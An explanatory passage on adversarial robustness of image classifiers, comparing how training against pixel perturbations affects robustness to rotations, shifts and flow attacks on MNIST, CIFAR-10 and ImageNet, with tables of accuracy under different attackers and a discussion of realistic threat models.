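Training a network against changes to pixel values can make it more robust to one kind of spatial attack and less robust to another. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) distinguish flow attacks, which shift individual pixels by different amounts, from attacks that rotate, shift or stretch the whole picture. They trained networks against changes to pixel values using increasing numbers of PGD steps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (photographs in 256 categories). As robustness to these changes rose,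 accuracy under flow attacks also rose, while accuracy under rotations and shifts tended to fall.

The first result agrees with Kaufmann and colleagues' figures for warping on ImageNet, where pixel training at 8/255 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 4.4% to 11.8%. The second is less certain. Sun and colleagues searched rotations and shifts with a gradient attack on six parameters, and a similar attack on three parameters made pixel training on CIFAR-10 look very harmful when grid search showed a slight benefit.

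The table uses grid results from Engstrom and colleagues. As in the work of Sun and colleagues, it includes only pictures that the network classifies correctly when unaltered, because pixel training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Share still correct under the grid | MNIST, standard | MNIST, pixel-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 90.4% | 34.6% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
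| Rotations only | 71.5% | 73.0% | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| Rotations and shifts | 26.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.5% |

On MNIST, pixel training greatly reduced robustness to shifts but barely reduced robustness to rotations. On CIFAR-10, it made little difference to either. With a thorough search, the conflict between pixel and spatial robustness therefore appears only for shifts on MNIST, so it doesn't seem to be general.

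Sun and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in what the networks respond to. Using maps of which pixels most affect the output, they found that networks trained against pixel perturbations rely mainly on the outlines of objects, while networks trained against rotations and shifts use information from across the image. This might explain the conflict, but it would also have to explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

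*Position* (2024), a survey of robustness to attacks that developers did not foresee, notes that when a defence resists one attack, researchers have little understanding of which others it will resist. An evaluator who needs to know whether a defence resists rotations therefore has to test it against them.

### Choosing a set that a real attacker would use

A common scale cannot determine which sets matter for a particular system. Real attackers are not bound by $\ell_p$ limits, as Kang and colleagues note, citing a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. Advertisers change the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers, and researchers have fooled face-recognition systems with patterned glasses. These changes can be visible because the target has no original picture for comparison. Kang and colleagues therefore include visible changes in their tests.

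Rotations and shifts can also occur without an attacker, because a camera may be crooked or off-centre. In that case, accuracy on typical rotations may be more relevant than worst-case accuracy. If a system accepts uploaded pictures, someone can deliberately try several rotations, so worst-case accuracy matters more.

A realistic threat model also has to specify the adversary's access and budget, and these can change the answer to the opening question. The table compares the same two kinds of change on standard ResNet-50 networks with 75% to 76% accuracy on unaltered images.

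| Attacker | Pixel changes | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one random change | 74.1% | 63.39% |
| Has no weights | 64.0% to 67.9%, with pictures made on other networks | 47.83%, with ten random tries |
| Runs the strongest attack in these studies | 0.0%, with PGD | 31.42%, with a 775-point grid |

In the first two rows, rotations and shifts lower accuracy more than pixel changes do. The attackers in the second row have different resources. The one who changes pixels needs another network but sends no test queries, while the one who rotates and shifts images sends ten. With thousands of queries, a search such as Square Attack could make pixel changes much more effective without access to the weights. But for someone who can send only a few pictures to an ordinary classifier, rotating them is probably the better attack, even though pixel changes lower accuracy more in the worst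 case.
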